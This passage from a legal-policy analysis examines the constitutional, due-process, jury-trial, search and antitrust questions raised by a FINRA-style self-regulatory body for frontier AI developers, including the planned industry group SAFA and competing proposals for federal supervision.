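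The safest course under *Lebron* would be to copy the Horseracing Authority. Developers would incorporate the body and choose its first board, and Congress would recognise it afterwards. The voluntary body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan could be that body. But the companies would then pick the first directors of their own regulator, who would help pick their successors.

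## What rights would an AI developer have against the body?

If developers incorporate the body themselves, it is more likely to count as private and so not be subject to the Appointments Clause. But if it is private, developers would also lose most of their constitutional rights against it. The Bill of Rights restricts the government, and a private organisation must comply with it only when its conduct is "state action", meaning conduct that counts as the government's own.

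In *OHO Order 26-13* (2026), a FINRA hearing officer applied this rule to Jeffrey Stanley, whom FINRA had accused of failing to supervise a brokerage's cash management business. Stanley demanded a jury and argued that hearing officers on FINRA's payroll could not judge its cases fairly. The officer rejected both arguments, mainly because FINRA is not a state actor. Close regulation by the SEC does not make it one, because the government is responsible for a private decision only if it coerced or significantly encouraged that decision. The SEC has no role in a FINRA case unless someone later seeks its review. Although a FINRA employee wrote the order, courts have also held that FINRA is not a state actor. The order quotes a 2020 ruling that every court to examine the question had reached the same answer.

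Courts are more willing to treat SROs as part of the government when that protects the SRO. Hammond notes they frequently do so when deciding whether an SRO is immune from ordinary lawsuits. If the body wrongly blocked a developer's launch, the developer might therefore have no constitutional claim, because the body is private, and still be unable to recover its lost sales, because the body has a regulator's immunity.

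Whether something counts as state action depends on the particular act as well as the organisation. If CAISI told the body to investigate a certain laboratory, the laboratory could argue that the investigation was a government act. A penalty that takes effect only when a government official imposes it is also a government act. A statute written to satisfy the Fifth Circuit, with an official deciding each serious penalty, would therefore give developers some of the rights they would lack under an arrangement like FINRA's.

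### Can companies write the rules for a competitor?

A developer could bring one due process claim even if the body is not a state actor, because the claim challenges the statute that gives the body its power. Congress acts when it gives companies power over their rivals, whatever the legal status of the body they use. This was part of the objection in *Carter Coal*, and the D.C. Circuit developed it further in *Association of American Railroads v. United States Department of Transportation* (2016).

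Amtrak runs most of its passenger trains on track that belongs to freight railroads. A 2008 law told Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration to jointly write standards for punctuality and service. If trains missed the standards for two consecutive quarters, another agency could investigate whether a freight railroad was to blame, and the railroad might have to pay Amtrak. The Supreme Court had already decided that Amtrak was part of the government, so the private nondelegation doctrine no longer applied.

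The freight railroads still won, because Judge Janice Rogers Brown reasoned that a body with a financial stake may not regulate its competitors, even if it is public. Congress had told Amtrak to maximise its revenue and, in any year when Amtrak received no federal aid, had let it pay its executives more than comparable railroads paid theirs. Amtrak competed with the freight companies for time on the same track, though not for passengers. She concluded that Congress could let Amtrak "compete, as market participants, or regulate, as official bodies", but not both.

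The opinion is ambiguous about whether government supervision can cure the problem. Brown wrote that it would not have saved the scheme in *Carter Coal*. But in a footnote she accepted that the Supreme Court had upheld joint regulation by an interested group and an agency. She distinguished those cases on the ground that an arbitrator could overrule the Railroad Administration, so it could not hold out against Amtrak. The same court took the more lenient view two years later. According to Justia's *Association of American Railroads v. DOT* (2018), it struck out the arbitrator and left the rest of the process in place, because without the arbitrator no standard could take effect unless a neutral agency approved it.

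Suppose an AI body has nine directors, and five of them come from large laboratories that sell access to closed models. Those five vote to require that every frontier developer be able to withdraw a model after release. The rule shuts out a developer that publishes its weights, and some of that developer's customers move to the laboratories behind the rule. After the 2018 decision, the rule would probably survive if the supervising agency had been free to reject it. It would be much more likely to be struck down if it took effect because the agency missed a deadline, since no neutral official would have approved it. An agency that had to approve every rule consistent with the statute would also be a weak safeguard, unless the statute required it to consider harm to competition, as the Exchange Act requires the SEC to do for FINRA's rules.

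The open-weight developer's objection would fail if it were only that the directors disliked open models. In 1979 the Supreme Court let Texas reserve most seats on its optometry board for members of one professional association, and said that commercial optometrists had no right to a sympathetic regulator. The D.C. Circuit once allowed a federal trade commissioner who had publicly called for limits on children's advertising to help write them, because only an "unalterably closed mind" would disqualify him. Even if a director sincerely believes that open weights are dangerous, the constitutional problem is that his employer sells competing closed models.

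Courts are stricter about bias when someone judges an individual case. They have overturned fines imposed by a mayor who kept some of the money, and disqualified optometrists who stood to gain from the charges they were hearing. The panel that heard one FINRA case in 2018 had a FINRA hearing officer and two employees of unrelated member firms, according to the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *Petitioner's Opening Brief* (2025). A small AI body could rarely find unrelated panellists within its own industry.

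Congress could deal with most of this. It could bar industry directors from voting on rules that would exclude a competitor, and keep industry employees off hearing panels. Neither measure would add delay. Review by a neutral agency would take time, but the private nondelegation doctrine already requires it.

Congress can also write fair procedures into the statute. The Exchange Act requires FINRA to bring specific charges, notify the accused, let him defend himself and keep a record, as the US District Court for the Western District of North Carolina explained in Frank Black's case. Such rights can help the accused without a constitutional ruling. The SEC lifted Black's lifetime bar and halved his $146,000 fine partly because FINRA had been late in handing over notes, and FINRA later dropped the charges the SEC sent back. But Black got this result only after a long delay at the SEC, so a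 developer would need a deadline for the agency's review as much as a hearing.

### When could a developer demand a jury?

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law", roughly the kinds of case that English law courts heard in the eighteenth century. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that when the SEC seeks to fine someone for securities fraud, it must sue in federal court, where the defendant can have a jury, rather than use its own hearings. The Court reasoned that securities fraud closely resembles common-law fraud, and that only common-law courts could order money penalties meant to punish. It also held that the case did not fall under the exception for "public rights", a category that includes patents and lets Congress send some disputes to agencies.

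*Jarkesy* does not cover every penalty. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the SEC has historically barred people from the securities industry through its own proceedings and that the D.C. Circuit has approved the practice.

The hearing officer in Stanley's case thought *Jarkesy* irrelevant to FINRA because FINRA is private. Judge Howell likewise wrote in Alpine's case that a private membership organisation does not need a jury to fine its members. But she could decide every count except Alpine's jury claim, which has to go straight to a court of appeals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026).

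Two judges in the Sixth Circuit's *Smith v. SEC* (2026) were more sympathetic to the idea of a jury. Eric Smith was the majority owner of a Michigan company whose brokerage subsidiary was a member of FINRA, but he refused to register himself. FINRA found that he had raised $130,000 from four investors using misleading documents. It barred him from the industry and ordered him to repay the money, and the SEC upheld both penalties.

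In March 2026 the court ruled that FINRA had authority over Smith because he controlled a member firm. It could not consider his demand for a jury because he had never raised it with the SEC, and the Exchange Act bars courts from hearing such objections unless the person had a reasonable ground for not raising them earlier. Smith argued that the SEC was not competent to judge its own structure, but the court replied that the SEC often rules on constitutional claims. He also argued that *Jarkesy* had changed the law, but the court said it had applied an older precedent. *Jarkesy* had also come out almost two months before the SEC decided his case, so he could have asked to file another brief. Finally, he argued that the SEC would certainly have rejected his objection, and the court answered that an argument is not futile merely because it will probably lose. An AI developer under a similar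 statute would have to raise every constitutional objection early, even with an agency that was sure to reject it.

Judge Chad Readler nevertheless wrote that Smith "may well have been entitled to a jury trial" if he had objected in time. FINRA had assured the court that it only aided the SEC, so Smith dropped his private nondelegation claim. Readler accepted that assurance. If FINRA only assists the SEC, then the SEC imposed the penalty, and *Jarkesy* applies to the SEC. An AI body would face the same problem, because the more convincingly it showed that it was subordinate to an agency, the harder it would be to argue that its fines were purely private.

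Readler added that the order to repay investors was a common-law remedy, because the money would come from Smith's own funds and would go to FINRA if he couldn't find the investors. The SEC had pointed to the long tradition of exchanges disciplining their members. Readler answered that those members, unlike Smith, had consented.

Judge Eric Murphy asked whether even a registered broker really consents. In the early nineteenth century, brokers could trade in coffeehouses or on the street without joining an exchange. Since 1983 they have had to join a registered body or leave the business. Murphy saw this as a possible "unconstitutional condition", in which the government makes people give up a right in order to get a benefit. He doubted that Congress could attach such terms on the ground that working as a broker is a favour it grants, much as parole is a favour to a prisoner, because it could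 then impose compulsory arbitration on almost anyone who works. His doubt would apply easily to frontier AI, where developers can now release models without joining any such body.

These remarks do not bind later courts, and the third judge, Rachel Bloomekatz, objected to the majority discussing a claim it could not decide. But Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), another law firm, calls Readler's analysis a roadmap for future litigants. On 10 June, Smith's lawyers asked for a rehearing, arguing that people should not have to bring a constitutional challenge first to the agency whose structure they are challenging, according to AltsWire's *Sixth Circuit Upholds FINRA Jurisdiction Over Unregistered Broker-Dealer Controllers*. The investor Mark Cuban and several advocacy groups filed briefs in support, as Bloomberg Law's *Mark Cuban, Legal Groups Back Consultant Seeking Jury Trial* (2026) reports.

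An AI developer's right to a jury would probably depend on the charge and the penalty. Google wants developers to attest that they followed their safety frameworks, and a fine for a false attestation would closely resemble a fine for fraud. Releasing a model without a required test has no obvious common-law equivalent, although a company might compare a fine for careless security to a common-law negligence claim. *Jarkesy* gives little support for a jury when the penalty is an order to suspend a release, because such an order doesn't demand money.

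Congress could guarantee a jury trial by requiring the supervising agency to sue for any fine that a developer contests. Civil cases often take two years or more to reach a jury, but the existing route can also be slow. FINRA charged Smith in August 2017, and the SEC did not finish the case until August 2024, two weeks after the Sixth Circuit ordered it to answer his complaint about the delay. A fine punishes past conduct, so waiting for a jury would not leave a dangerous model on the market. The agency would still need a faster way to suspend such a model.

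### Documents, testimony and searches

Much of the body's work would be asking developers for training records, incident logs and engineers' accounts of failed tests. FINRA's demands for records and testimony differ from a government subpoena mainly in the consequences of refusing.

| | Federal agency's subpoena | FINRA's demand |
|---|---|---|
| How the regulator enforces it | It asks a court to order compliance | It brings its own disciplinary case |
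| Risk of refusing before a court rules | Usually small | Suspension or a bar |
| A witness who fears prosecution | Can decline to answer | Can decline, but may lose the right to work |
| Can prosecutors get the answers? | Yes | Yes |

The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to give evidence that could incriminate them. Companies do not have this right, so it would protect an engineer or executive but not the developer. In *D.L. Cromwell Investments v. NASD Regulation* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to let brokers under criminal investigation use it against NASD, FINRA's predecessor, because NASD was conducting its own inquiry. In a passage that FINRA quotes against Stanley, the court said the amendment limits a private body only when its actions are "fairly attributable" to the government.

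An AI body that tested models alongside federal agencies, as Hassabis proposes, would find it harder to show that its inquiries were independent of the government. If officials helped choose the questions after a security incident, an engineer would have a good argument that the government was compelling the answers. In 2006 the SEC set aside NASD's bar on the banker Frank Quattrone, who had refused to testify, because NASD had not properly considered his evidence that it was working jointly with the government.

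Congress could require engineers to answer the body's questions and forbid prosecutors to use their answers against them. In 1967, the Supreme Court gave similar protection to police officers whose employer had threatened to fire them for staying silent. Granting immunity would cause little delay, although the Justice Department would want to approve each grant so that a private body did not spoil a criminal case.

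A company that gives its lawyers' confidential memos to a regulator may lose the right to withhold them from people who sue it later. Congress has protected banks from this when they share such documents with their supervisors, and it could extend the same protection to AI developers without causing delays.

Companies do have rights against unreasonable searches under the Fourth Amendment. Government inspectors generally need a warrant to enter business premises without consent, though the Supreme Court exempts a few closely regulated trades, such as firearms dealing and mining. Whether a private AI body would need one again depends on state action. The best precedent for a developer is a 2016 appeals court opinion by Neil Gorsuch, before he joined the Supreme Court, about a non-profit centre for missing and exploited children that had opened a suspect's email. In the opinion, which the Sixth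 Circuit quotes in *Smith*, he wrote that a body with law-enforcement powers beyond those of private citizens is typically "a governmental entity." A private body with a legal right to enter a laboratory's servers would fit that description well.

A statute could settle the matter by requiring the body to get a court order whenever a developer objects to a demand or an inspection. Developers would probably comply with routine requests, so the requirement wouldn't delay most of them. A contested request might take weeks or months, which is too long if someone is stealing a model's weights. For emergencies, Congress could let a judge approve access the same day and hear the developer's objections afterwards.

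### Would approval before release restrict speech?

Murphy's argument about conditions also extends to speech. He notes that Congress may limit what people say inside a programme it funds, but may not use the money to control what they say elsewhere. A developer could argue that publishing a model or its weights is speech, and that the government may not make publication conditional on approval. Because Congress would be imposing the condition, the objection would apply equally if a public agency gave the approval. A statute could reduce the risk, without slowing the review, by limiting it to what a model can do and forbidding reviewers to consider opinions in the model's output.

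## What can an industry body do without legal force?

Developers can create an industry body by contract and remain free to leave it. Such a body avoids most of the constitutional objections to a private regulator because Congress gives it no power over anyone, but it has to get results without government authority.

### The plan for SAFA

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning such a body, called SAFA. The three companies were discussing it before 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September and said the idea came from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

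Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted federal oversight but decided to go ahead without it after the White House plan stalled. They hoped to launch their safety group by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. 李 adds in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House had told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

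SAFA would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. It would also specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, which would help if it replaced vague promises with ones an auditor could check. But its enforcement powers remain undefined (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

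The working group has not settled whether SAFA should run tests itself or only support other testers. Some members think CAISI lacks the resources to test increasingly complex models and want SAFA to add its own evaluations. Nobody has decided how the two would divide the work.

Meta and many open-source developers would be outside the first round of evaluations. SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, so its standards might later apply to those developers. But without legal force, SAFA could only invite them to take part. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

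As of early December 2026, SAFA still appears to be a plan. In September the working group was considering well-known candidates for SAFA's leadership, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, but had not yet approached all of them.

The same three companies founded the Frontier Model Forum with Microsoft in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes guidance on safety practices, and its members have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. It doesn't certify auditors or judge whether a member's model is fit for release. SAFA would certify auditors and might come close to judging models, although it would start with fewer companies. In April Thomas proposed that Congress turn the Forum itself into the supervised SRO.

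One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and suggested that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies to respond to public worry. If SAFA published a result that embarrassed one of its founders, that would be some evidence against this suspicion.

### What a voluntary body can achieve

Shared tests would be useful even if no developer had to use them. If each developer measures biological risk in its own way, a customer or government official can't tell whose model is more dangerous. A common format for incident reports would help one company recognise a fault that another had already found.

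A voluntary body could also license people. Thomas suggests that each developer name safety officers, who would need a licence from the SRO to sign off on evaluations. He has a statutory body in mind, but SAFA could offer the same licence by contract. An officer who refused to approve a dangerous model could take her licence to another employer, and SAFA could revoke the licence of any officer who signed a false evaluation.

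SAFA's standards might also matter in lawsuits against companies that never joined. In an American negligence case, a jury can consider industry standards when it decides whether a company took reasonable care, but a company that met them can still be found negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs carried them. The court said that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution.

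The body cannot stop members from leaving, and a company has the most reason to leave when a failed test would delay a model that a rival is about to match. Members could make leaving expensive by each depositing money that they would forfeit if they broke the rules. Courts would probably enforce the forfeit if the amount was a reasonable estimate of the harm, but American contract law does not allow a forfeit designed purely to punish.

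Some private standards are nearly impossible to refuse. The card networks created the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, and no federal statute makes shops follow it. But shops accept it in the contract that lets them take cards, and a shop that refuses may lose the ability to take cards. Google, Microsoft and Amazon could try something similar by refusing to rent computing power to developers without a SAFA certificate. But if they agreed with each other to do this, an excluded developer could sue them for an illegal boycott.

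### When does safety cooperation become a cartel?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as price-fixing, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most technical standards under the "rule of reason", weighing how much an agreement helps competition against how much it harms it. A standard test would usually be lawful under this rule because it helps buyers compare products.

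Companies can still abuse the process. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, wanted to block a proposal to allow plastic conduit in an influential private electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote no, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court let a verdict for a plastic conduit maker stand, even though nobody had broken the association's rules. Closed-model developers that packed a SAFA vote against open models would risk similar liability.

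SAFA itself could be liable. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), volunteers with ties to the leading maker of a boiler safety device used the society's name to cast doubt on a competitor's product. The Court held the society liable even though it had gained nothing.

Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider an argument that competition itself was harmful. An agreement that every member will run the same biological test before release is therefore much safer legally than an agreement that no member will release a new model before March. Both might delay a product, but delay is the purpose of the second agreement.

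Four subscribers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements. They point to Amodei's essay of 12 September, according to *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal AI Slowdown Agreement* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

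The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies agreed to slow down, because companies may lawfully slow down for their own reasons, even at the same time. Executives who publicly endorse one another's views have not necessarily agreed to anything. But if SAFA adopted a rule on pace, its minutes would prove the agreement.

Successful antitrust plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. Suppose ten million people pay $20 a month, and an illegal slowdown makes three months of service worth 10% less. They would lose $60 million, and the companies would owe $180 million. The subscribers accept that companies may ask the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The law generally protects such lobbying, even by rivals acting together.

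The White House's instruction to agree on standards would not protect the companies either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or approval of a scheme by oil companies did not give the companies immunity, because they had not followed the procedure Congress had set.

### An exemption, or the Defense Production Act

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration's response was hostile (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.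 Earlier in the year, senators had at one stage secured a narrower exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

The antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. The Chamber, a business lobby, does not name them or say how many it asked. Several recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. A letter would help SAFA, but it would not stop a subscriber from suing. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves the companies more room than the debate over a waiver suggests.

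Under a 2004 federal law, a standards body that notifies the agencies of its work can limit its exposure to actual damages instead of triple damages. To qualify, it must follow open and balanced procedures. The law does not extend this protection to the companies that take part. SAFA might qualify if it admitted its critics, but its founders would still need their own protection.

The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilising industry, offers companies more protection from antitrust law. Section 708 lets the President sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors when conditions may directly threaten the national defence. An official draws up the agreement with the companies. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chair, must then find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. The agreement lasts up to five years unless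 the government renews it.

A participating company has a defence against antitrust lawsuits for what it does under the agreement, unless it acted in order to violate the antitrust laws. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Thomas suggests using it for a provisional SRO, which would submit its testing guidelines to CAISI for approval.

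Shared defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks would fit the Act well. A general slowdown would be harder to justify, because officials who see AI as a race with China would say it weakened the national defence. The procedure would also bring back the government oversight that SAFA's founders chose to do without, and it depends on an administration that has been hostile to their request for an exemption.

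### Adding an incentive

Governments can make a private standard more attractive without giving its authors the power to compel anyone. The table compares SAFA with several ways of doing this. Of these, the regulatory market comes closest to compulsion.

| | Who sets the standard | What a developer loses by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| SAFA | Its members | A certificate and some influence |
| Federal purchasing condition | A private body, with CAISI's approval | Government sales |
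| California's SB 813 | A state commission | Protection in some lawsuits |
| Regulatory market | Government sets the goals, private regulators the methods | Permission to deploy |
| EU code of practice | Experts appointed by the European Commission | A simpler way to show compliance |

**Federal purchasing.** Thomas would let federal agencies buy AI only from developers that meet the SRO's standards, once CAISI has approved those standards. The Defense Department already requires many contractors to pass a cybersecurity assessment by a private organization before they can win certain contracts. Such purchasing rules raise few delegation problems, because the government is deciding what to buy.

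The direct loss to a developer excluded from federal sales might be small. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for $1, so revenue was plainly not their aim. The pressure would be greater if defence contractors also had to use approved models. But the condition would be easier to challenge if it covered more than the models the government uses, because the President's power over federal purchasing is not a general power to regulate.

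SB 813, a California bill, would create a commission to license "independent verification organisations", which could give the developers they verify some protection from lawsuits. The bill was still pending in April 2026, and it lapsed unless both houses passed it before the two-year legislative session closed at the end of August.

The size of the benefit limits how strict such a scheme can be. Suppose a developer faces a 1% chance each year of a $5 billion judgment, an expected cost of $50 million. If verification halves that cost, it is worth $25 million a year. A developer that would lose $100 million by waiting for the verifier would rather skip verification. The incentive is weakest for disasters that would bankrupt the developer anyway. Thomas also objects that developers would have no direct role in setting the standards, so the commission would lack inside knowledge.

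A related proposal for "private governance" would let developers choose among several government-certified bodies. If one member failed seriously enough, the body could lose its certification and all its members could lose their legal protection. This would give members a reason to watch one another, much as nuclear utilities do. Thomas replies that this pressure would be weak in a body with only a few members.

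Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed going further by creating regulatory markets. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a limit on how often a model gives usable help with a weapon, and license private regulators to find ways of achieving them. Developers would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, but could switch to another with cheaper or better methods.

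Competition might produce better tests, but it could also produce lenient ones, as it did among credit rating agencies. The government would have to check the regulators' results, and Thomas argues that doing this properly would require it to run its own tests, duplicating their work. It could check a sample instead, as tax authorities do, though a small sample might miss a rare and catastrophic failure. In the United States, the scheme would also face the Fifth Circuit's objection to private enforcement, unless the private regulators only reported to an agency.

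### Europe's voluntary code has a law behind it

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, with additional safety duties for those who develop the most capable models. The code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, researchers and civil society. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

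The Act still applies to Meta even though it refused to join the code. A company outside the code must show by other means that it complies, and can expect more questions from the European Commission. From August 2026, the Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violating the Act. SAFA has no comparable law behind it, so a company that refuses to join does not have to show compliance in another way.

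European standards bodies are also writing technical standards under the Act. Once the Commission has accepted a standard and published a reference to it, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers. The company can still choose another method, which matters legally because Europe has its own limit on delegation.

The limit on delegation comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, had let two private bodies run a fund that subsidised imported scrap metal. They calculated what each steel company owed, and Meroni, an Italian company, challenged the decision ordering it to pay. The Court of Justice annulled that decision, holding that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers under strict supervision, but not wide discretion to make economic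 policy.

The case resembles the American dispute over the telephone fund, but the FCC adopts the rate itself, while the High Authority accepted the Brussels bodies' figures and could not add to them.

The Court of Justice relaxed the rule somewhat in 2014, when it let an EU financial agency ban certain trades in emergencies under detailed conditions. But that agency was public, and a private European body with discretion to decide which AI risks were acceptable would still be hard to justify under *Meroni*. Critics say standards bodies already make such choices in practice. Defenders usually reply that the standards are optional and that the Commission decides whether to recognise them.

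### When officials lean on a voluntary body

Officials could also use a voluntary body to impose demands that they have no legal power to make. An official who disliked a model could threaten SAFA's members with export controls unless SAFA refused to certify it, and the refusal would formally be SAFA's decision.

The Supreme Court dealt with a similar tactic in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It had no power to punish anyone, but its notices mentioned possible prosecution, and police officers visited to ask what the distributors had done about the lists. The Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship.

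*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to a financial regulator. The gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York, had offered to overlook violations by the insurance market Lloyd's if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court unanimously let the lawsuit proceed. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not use threats to punish or suppress its speech.

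Under *Vullo*, a court asks whether someone could reasonably understand an official's conduct, in context, as a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts weigh several factors, none of them decisive alone: the official's words and tone, whether the official has power over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing.

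The White House's reported request that the companies agree on standards looks more like encouragement than coercion. An official's threat to restore export controls unless SAFA rejected models that produce unwelcome political opinions would be a much stronger case of coercion. If the official made the same threat over a model's hacking ability, *Vullo* would help the developer only if a court treated releasing the model as speech. Otherwise the developer would have to argue that the official had exceeded the powers Congress granted.

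Even a good claim may come too late or bring no money. An appeals court later ruled that Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established rights. A developer also needs evidence of what an official privately told SAFA or its members, and those members may depend on the same official for their next release.

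## What would a workable compromise between government and industry contain?

The supervision that makes a private regulator lawful also slows it down. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026), the essay that sets out the Cato Institute's plan, argues that "the constitutional cure threatens the underlying justification" for such a body. Frazier's academic paper, *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, accepts much of the case for outside experts. The abstract on Legal Theory Blog cites the government's lack of expertise, its slow procedures, and institutions poorly suited to the research that better testing needs. Frazier calls this a serious but incomplete argument for delegation, because audited self-regulation has failed in recurring ways and faces constitutional barriers.

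The hardest case for any compromise is a decision to hold back a finished model, because it is both urgent and coercive. Speed and supervision conflict less in other tasks. A regulator needs to replace a leaked test question quickly, but doing so rarely takes away anyone's rights, while a fine takes away someone's money but can wait for a hearing.

### One body under a rebuilt CAISI

Thomas would keep FINRA's basic structure, with a single SRO under a federal supervisor. He thinks the SEC knows how to supervise SROs but lacks the expertise and security clearances to evaluate models for biological or cyber threats. A new independent agency could take years to set up, and interagency committees have proved cumbersome. He would therefore split CAISI and make the part that tests models before release the supervisor. That part would stay in the Commerce Department but leave the National Institute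 of Standards and Technology, which is not a regulator.

Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Developers would elect the industry governors jointly, so no company would have a guaranteed seat from which to push rules that mainly hurt its rivals. Safety officers from the member companies would form a committee that reports directly to the board, so an engineer could raise a danger without relying on her employer to pass the warning on.

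Thomas worries that the SRO would write one adequate set of rules and then stop. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the power grid's SRO to propose a standard, but Thomas says it can't impose consequences for an inadequate response. The SEC can rewrite its SROs' rules. Thomas would give the AI supervisor both powers, so it could request a rule by a statutory deadline and write its own if the SRO failed to respond adequately.

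He would also protect the SRO from a supervisor that tried to take over the drafting. The supervisor could edit rules only within the SRO's listed subjects. It would have to give reasons, take public comment on its requests, and face court review in a dispute. These limits are reasonable, but they add some of the delay that Frazier warns about.

The supervisor could also enforce the rules directly against developers. Thomas expects it to concentrate on imposing large fines and suspending models already in use, while the SRO handles examinations and lighter sanctions such as extra testing. If the SRO neglected a case, the supervisor could take it over.

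Thomas's levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the SRO, with Congress setting a minimum and maximum rate. A 0.1% levy on a hypothetical $300 billion in annual spending on computing power would raise $300 million, enough to pay 300 engineers at his benchmark salary of $1 million. The minimum is important because the supervisor would approve the SRO's budget and might otherwise underfund an SRO it disliked.

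### Several evaluators under existing agencies

Frazier would rather have several private evaluators, each under an agency that already knows the field. The evaluator for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which capabilities bring a model under the rules and set a minimum standard for every evaluator.

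Under the Cato Institute essay's proposal, private bodies would compete to develop better tests and audit one another's work. An evaluator that found a minor fault could issue a provisional certificate with a deadline for repairs. An agency would make any coercive decisions itself or review them before they took effect. Congress would set deadlines for that review, name a court to hear appeals from excluded developers, and decide whether developers could release a model with interim safeguards during an appeal.

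This arrangement suits a model built for a single purpose, which could skip irrelevant tests. A frontier model can do many things, so it would need to pass tests by several evaluators. If three evaluators each finish on time in 90% of cases, and their delays are unrelated, all three finish on time in only 73% (0.9³). Also, no existing agency obviously regulates loss of control over AI, so CAISI would probably have to. It would then do much of the work of the central regulator that Frazier wants to avoid.

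Competition could also lead developers to shop for lenient evaluators, as bond issuers did among credit rating agencies. Frazier relies partly on CAISI's minimum standard to prevent this. The standard would rule out the worst evaluators, but a developer could still choose the one that did least beyond the minimum. Assigning evaluators at random, as Anthropic suggests, would be better protection.

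### Keeping industry money away from the definition of safety

The Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy proposes a different division, based on who pays for each part of the work:

- **Specifications**, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean, would receive no money from AI companies.
- **Shared testing tools** would be the industry's contribution, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering body that develops AI benchmarks.
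- **Evaluations** would be the work of institutions with a record of serving the public interest. The RAND Corporation could supply expertise in national security, and the Center for Democracy & Technology expertise in civil rights.

According to the paper, board composition alone probably cannot keep a regulator independent because of "composition drift", in which public representatives acquire conflicts of interest that gradually change a board's priorities. Neutral funding would help, but the paper does not say where it would come from. Annual appropriations would make the specifications dependent on Congress and the President, and a foundation whose donors owned shares in AI companies would not be neutral.

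International accounting standards offer another way to handle industry funding. Gadinis explains that since 2001 the members of the board that writes them have worked full-time, given up their ties to accounting firms, and drawn salaries from a foundation they do not control. Industry money is easier to accept if it passes through such a foundation. The arrangement has a long record, and more than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

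The Council on Foreign Relations design could also exclude too much of the engineers' knowledge. Company engineers would help build the testing tools, but people outside the companies would define an acceptable result. The specification writers should at least publish drafts and answer the engineers' objections. The design doesn't specify who could stop a dangerous release, so it also needs a public decision-maker.

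### Access to the models

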